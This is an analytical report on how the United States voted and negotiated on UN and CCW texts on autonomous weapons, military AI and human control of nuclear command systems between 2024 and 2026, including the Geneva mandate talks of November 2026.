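The October 2026 draft resolution on autonomous weapons, L.37, gave the United States more to object to than the 2025 text. It called on the CCW to move to negotiations, whereas the 2025 text had asked it only to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to negotiations. L.37 still left the work to the CCW and did not specify what kind of instrument should result. In committee, it received seven more yes votes than the 2025 text and the same number of no votes.

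The U.S. has long opposed starting negotiations, so its vote does not have to reflect a wider change of attitude. The UN's summary, as reported by 日本時事新聞, lists the five states that opposed the draft. Asked the same week about a plan for treaty talks in Geneva, a State Department spokesman told Løvold that the department did not comment on ongoing negotiations.

As of early November, the plenary had yet to vote on the committee's drafts. In 2024 and 2025 it adopted the autonomous weapons resolutions in the first two days of December.

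### The CCW Review Conference of November 2026

The committee vote came less than three weeks before the CCW parties met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, where they would decide what the GGE should do next. Two proposals for negotiations were already circulating.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted an expert group to negotiate a new protocol over 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft that year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan, which named no particular prohibitions. It would have built on the elements agreed in September, including whatever remained after the U.S. and Russian cuts. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and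 a draft protocol by the end of the talks.

Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported on the opening day that the United States and Russia looked set to resist. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The count comes from a campaign group, but The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) also reports that nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on binding rules.

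*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the successive drafts he describes show what each side was arguing about. Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority then supported Schialer's plan, and a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline.

By Thursday evening the main parts of the plan were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which was close to the GGE's existing task. Another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Delegates had also drafted a sentence under which the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary". This resembled the 2023 U.S. argument that clarifying current law should come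 first.

The supporters of a treaty kept making concessions on Friday night. They first accepted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions with the presumption of a protocol, and then gave up the presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

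The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat presiding, described this as the start of drafting. The Associated Press said opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had diluted the deal, which leaves open whether any future measures will bind states.

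Løvold blames both governments in his headline, but in his account of the last night it was Russia that refused the final compromises. He says the United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock version if Russia had not refused, because Russia's refusal meant it did not have to answer.

Less than a month after voting against a call for negotiations on an instrument, the United States let the final text pass in Geneva, allowing two years of work on an instrument to begin. This decision is more informative than its votes in New York because in Geneva its objection alone would have blocked the mandate.

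The two decisions are compatible if Washington's objection was to a commitment to negotiate. Elaborating an instrument does not commit any state to a treaty, and the parties would need consensus again to adopt the result as a binding protocol. The United States also had a reason to avoid a complete breakdown, which would have strengthened the case for moving the negotiations to a forum where it has no veto. Belgium had warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW. Løvold argues that even the weaker deal means states serious about rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW.

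## The resolution on AI in the military domain: for in 2024, against in 2025

On 6 November 2025, the United States voted against a Dutch and South Korean draft resolution on AI in the military domain, after supporting the first version a year earlier. It also opposed Austria's draft on autonomous weapons that day. The reversal on military AI is easier to explain than the one on autonomous weapons because the U.S. delegation put its reasons in writing.

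### How the subject reached the General Assembly

The resolution grew out of a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as a Dutch initiative to take the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and involve companies and researchers as well as governments. The first met in The Hague in February 2023 and the second in Seoul in September 2024, according to Vestner and Cleobury's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The two host countries then sponsored a draft in the General Assembly, where every UN member could take part, including Russia, which the summits' organizers had not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine.

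The United States had good reason to favor the summits. It and NATO already used the phrase "responsible AI" often, and in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, Vestner and François-Blouin saw the Hague meeting as a way to bring the idea to more states. The United States also used that meeting to launch its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023).

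The declaration is not a treaty. Governments join by endorsing it, and more than 50 had done so by the end of 2024. They undertake, among other things, to:

- review AI systems for compliance with international law, particularly humanitarian law
- have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, including weapons
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it rigorously for that purpose
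- train the people who use it to understand its limits
- reduce unintended bias
- keep the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways

Each government judges for itself whether it has done enough, since the declaration sets up no body to check.

### The 2024 resolution

The Dutch and South Korean draft, L.43, became resolution 79/239. It affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to military AI at every stage from development to use. Like the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, it asks the Secretary-General to collect views from governments and others and write a report. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Paoli, 2025) notes that the resolution recognizes the opportunities of military AI as well as the risks.

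The resolution also limits overlap with the Geneva talks by asking the Secretary-General to focus the report on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems.

The First Committee approved the draft by 165–2–6, and the plenary adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159–2–5. The United States voted for it. Reaching Critical Will lists eight states that explained their votes, and the United States is not one of them. By contrast, when it voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, it attached several conditions.

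One reason for the difference is that the U.S. case for keeping autonomous weapons in the CCW hardly applied to this resolution. Most military AI is not a weapon, so a General Assembly report on it took no work away from the GGE. Belarus told the committee in 2025 that existing bodies, including the GGE, were the right place for military AI too, but no CCW body was dealing with the whole subject.

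The resolution also resembled the U.S. declaration in substance. Both accept military AI if governments use it responsibly, both cover a system's whole life, and neither asks for a treaty. Russia voted no partly because of this resemblance. According to the United Nations transcript, it complained in 2025 that the resolutions promoted "an exclusively Western approach" built on responsible use, a concept it said was unknown to humanitarian law. Mexico voted yes but similarly worried that the sponsors were deciding in advance what "responsible" meant.

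The resolution differs from the declaration in two ways that later mattered to the United States. The resolution includes human rights law alongside humanitarian law, whereas the declaration singles out humanitarian law. The resolution also gives the UN a task, while the declaration leaves everything to the governments that endorse it.

### The 2025 draft

The Secretary-General's report came out in June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes it as his first on military AI. The sponsors based their next draft, L.46, on the report. The draft's main addition was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

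| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | Plenary | U.S. vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024) | Governments' views and a report | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | Yes |
| 80/58 (2025) | Three days of informal exchanges | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | No |

The other four votes against it in the plenary came from Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

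In its explanation of vote, the United States warned that the draft risked being a first step towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI and over American soldiers. It said that trying to determine the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It called itself the "gold standard" for using AI, and pointed out that the Pentagon had been the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. It welcomed work with other countries on the subject, but "outside the UN".

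The Netherlands had tried to answer this kind of worry before the vote. Its delegate said the sponsors proposed to go step by step because some states were ready to move quickly and others were still working out national policies. "We do not presume a fixed endpoint," the delegate added, saying that states would define one together as their understanding grew.

### What the text of L.46 supports

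Under L.46, states were to discuss the Secretary-General's report for three days, and the UN's disarmament office was to write a factual summary for the First Committee. Participants had no mandate to negotiate or decide anything, and the arrangement ended with the meeting. The Secretariat put the extra cost at about $78,000. L.46 gives the UN no control over anyone's AI. Even if the Assembly later adopted a set of rules, its vote could not bind the United States to them.

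The U.S. delegation spoke of a risk and a path, though, and that claim is better supported. The mandate reproduced by UNODA has states discuss "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", which allows them to talk about new rules. South Korea called the exchanges part of a "step by step process". The open endpoint neither requires nor rules out a treaty or a permanent body.

*Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) describes the exchanges as the second stage of a process that the 2024 resolution started. The United States had voted for the first stage, whose report was meant to catalogue proposals for rules. If it feared where such discussions might lead, it could have said so then. The administration's tolerance for any UN role in AI changed more than the nature of the process did.

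In the same speech, the United States joined the consensus on a permanent UN mechanism for discussing how states behave in cyberspace, which the Secretariat expected to cost nearly $1 million in 2026 alone. It insisted that the mechanism must not add exorbitant costs and rejected some language on gender and development, but it did not call the mechanism a threat to sovereignty. Cyber talks at the UN are older, and the new mechanism works by consensus, so the United States can block an outcome it dislikes. Even so, accepting a permanent body on cyberspace while refusing three days of talks on military AI shows that the objection was specifically to AI.

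The U.S. delegate also gave the committee a reason that is missing from the written statement. The United States rejected the draft's references to human rights law, which it said was not relevant to the topic. This was a change from 2023, when it voted for a paragraph on human rights in the autonomous weapons resolution, and from 2024, when no state voted against operative paragraph 1 of the military AI text, on international law.

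The votes on individual paragraphs help distinguish this objection from the others. The United States did not say how it voted on each paragraph, but Russia and Iran announced most of their votes in advance.

| Paragraph of L.46 | Subject | Yes–no–abstain | States whose speeches point to a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 2 | International law, including human rights law | 145–1–11 | United States |
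| Preambular 3 | Responsible use | 148–2–7 | Russia, Iran |
| Preambular 10 | Responsible use | 147–2–8 | Russia, Iran |
| Operative 1 | International law, including human rights law | 144–1–12 | United States |
| Operative 9 | Purpose of the exchanges | 148–3–6 | Russia |
| Operative 10 | Format of the exchanges | 143–4–7 | Russia |

If Russia and Iran voted as they said they would, the United States did not vote against either paragraph on responsible use, which is consistent with its own declaration. The United States almost certainly cast the only vote against each of the two paragraphs on international law, since Russia had said it would abstain on both.

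India rejected the human rights language too, telling the committee that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that human rights law was outside the committee's subject. It abstained on the same two paragraphs and then voted for the resolution. The United States could have done the same, so its objection to the human rights language does not by itself explain its vote. Its objection to the UN's role explains the vote, because a state that holds that objection has no reason to support any version of the text.

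Several supporters thought the draft was too weak. Mexico regretted the resistance to clear references to human control. Egypt, which had helped prepare the text, also wanted firmer wording on human control and did not want the opportunities of military AI given the same weight as its dangers.

### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first of their kind under UN auspices.

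The experts nevertheless included an American system, Maven, among the applications they described. U.S. forces had used the software to help find targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Many speakers warned that such tools speed up decisions in combat and leave people less time to judge, which could widen a conflict by accident or kill more civilians.

The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants reached no consensus on the proposals but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

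The discussion was mainly about what should come next, according to Just Security. Most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a body that any member state can join and that usually meets over several years. Some wanted it to address practical matters such as how to design responsible systems. China supported a new process and criticized the absent United States for weak oversight of its AI companies. Russia would accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the major powers.

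These discussions partly confirmed the U.S. forecast. By the end of a three-day meeting with no fixed endpoint, there was wide support for a longer process. Still, a working group is a forum for discussion, and the states that wanted one had not agreed on any rules for it to produce. By staying away, the United States gave up the chance to argue for the narrow mandate and consensus rule that would have protected its interests.

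A consensus rule might not have been enough to win U.S. support. Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which already works by consensus, as the forum. Earlier in 2026 the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on that commission's agenda, for reasons similar to those it gave against L.46, and the commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods. The United States thus turned down a UN discussion in which it would have had a veto, but it has kept taking part in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, where it also has one.

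The offer to work outside the UN has not produced much either. Just Security reports that the United States suspended its efforts on the Political Declaration, although the document had considerable support among like-minded states. The United States has not rejected the REAIM summits, but it supports them less than before. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations, Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*. Kenya plans to host a fourth in April 2027.

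### The 2026 resolution

The sponsors returned to the First Committee in October 2026 with a text that provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), the committee adopted it on 30 October with 171 votes in favour, eight more than in 2025. The term "structured dialogue" suggests a process firmer than informal exchanges but weaker than the working group that many states had wanted in June. The sponsors had reason to be cautious because the CCW Review Conference would not decide the future of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons until three weeks later.

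It is unclear how the United States voted. To vote yes, it would have had to drop the position it took in 2025 and acted on in June, and a structured dialogue goes further in the direction it had warned about.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

In 2025 the United States also opposed resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's first on AI in the systems that command nuclear forces. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) summarizes the fear behind it, that false or corrupted data could mislead an AI system and push leaders into a hasty launch. The Assembly demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of these systems, including any that use AI. The resolution passed 118–9–44 in the plenary, with much less support than the wider resolution on military AI.

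The United States explained this vote in a joint statement with France and the United Kingdom. Its separate written statement on that year's nuclear resolutions does not mention this one, and the United States made the "global governance" argument only about L.46. The voting suggests that nuclear policy mattered more here than AI, since France and the United Kingdom voted against this resolution but neither opposed nor abstained on L.46. The three governments often vote together against texts that press nuclear-armed states on disarmament.

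The United States had already supported the principle of human control. The first version of its Political Declaration, in February 2023, said that states should keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though the version that governments endorsed that November left this out. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that such decisions should stay with people.

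President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks recorded such an agreement. The agreement Bessent described is not limited to nuclear weapons, but requiring people to be involved is weaker than the "control and oversight" in resolution 80/23, because an officer who approves a list of targets without checking it is still involved.
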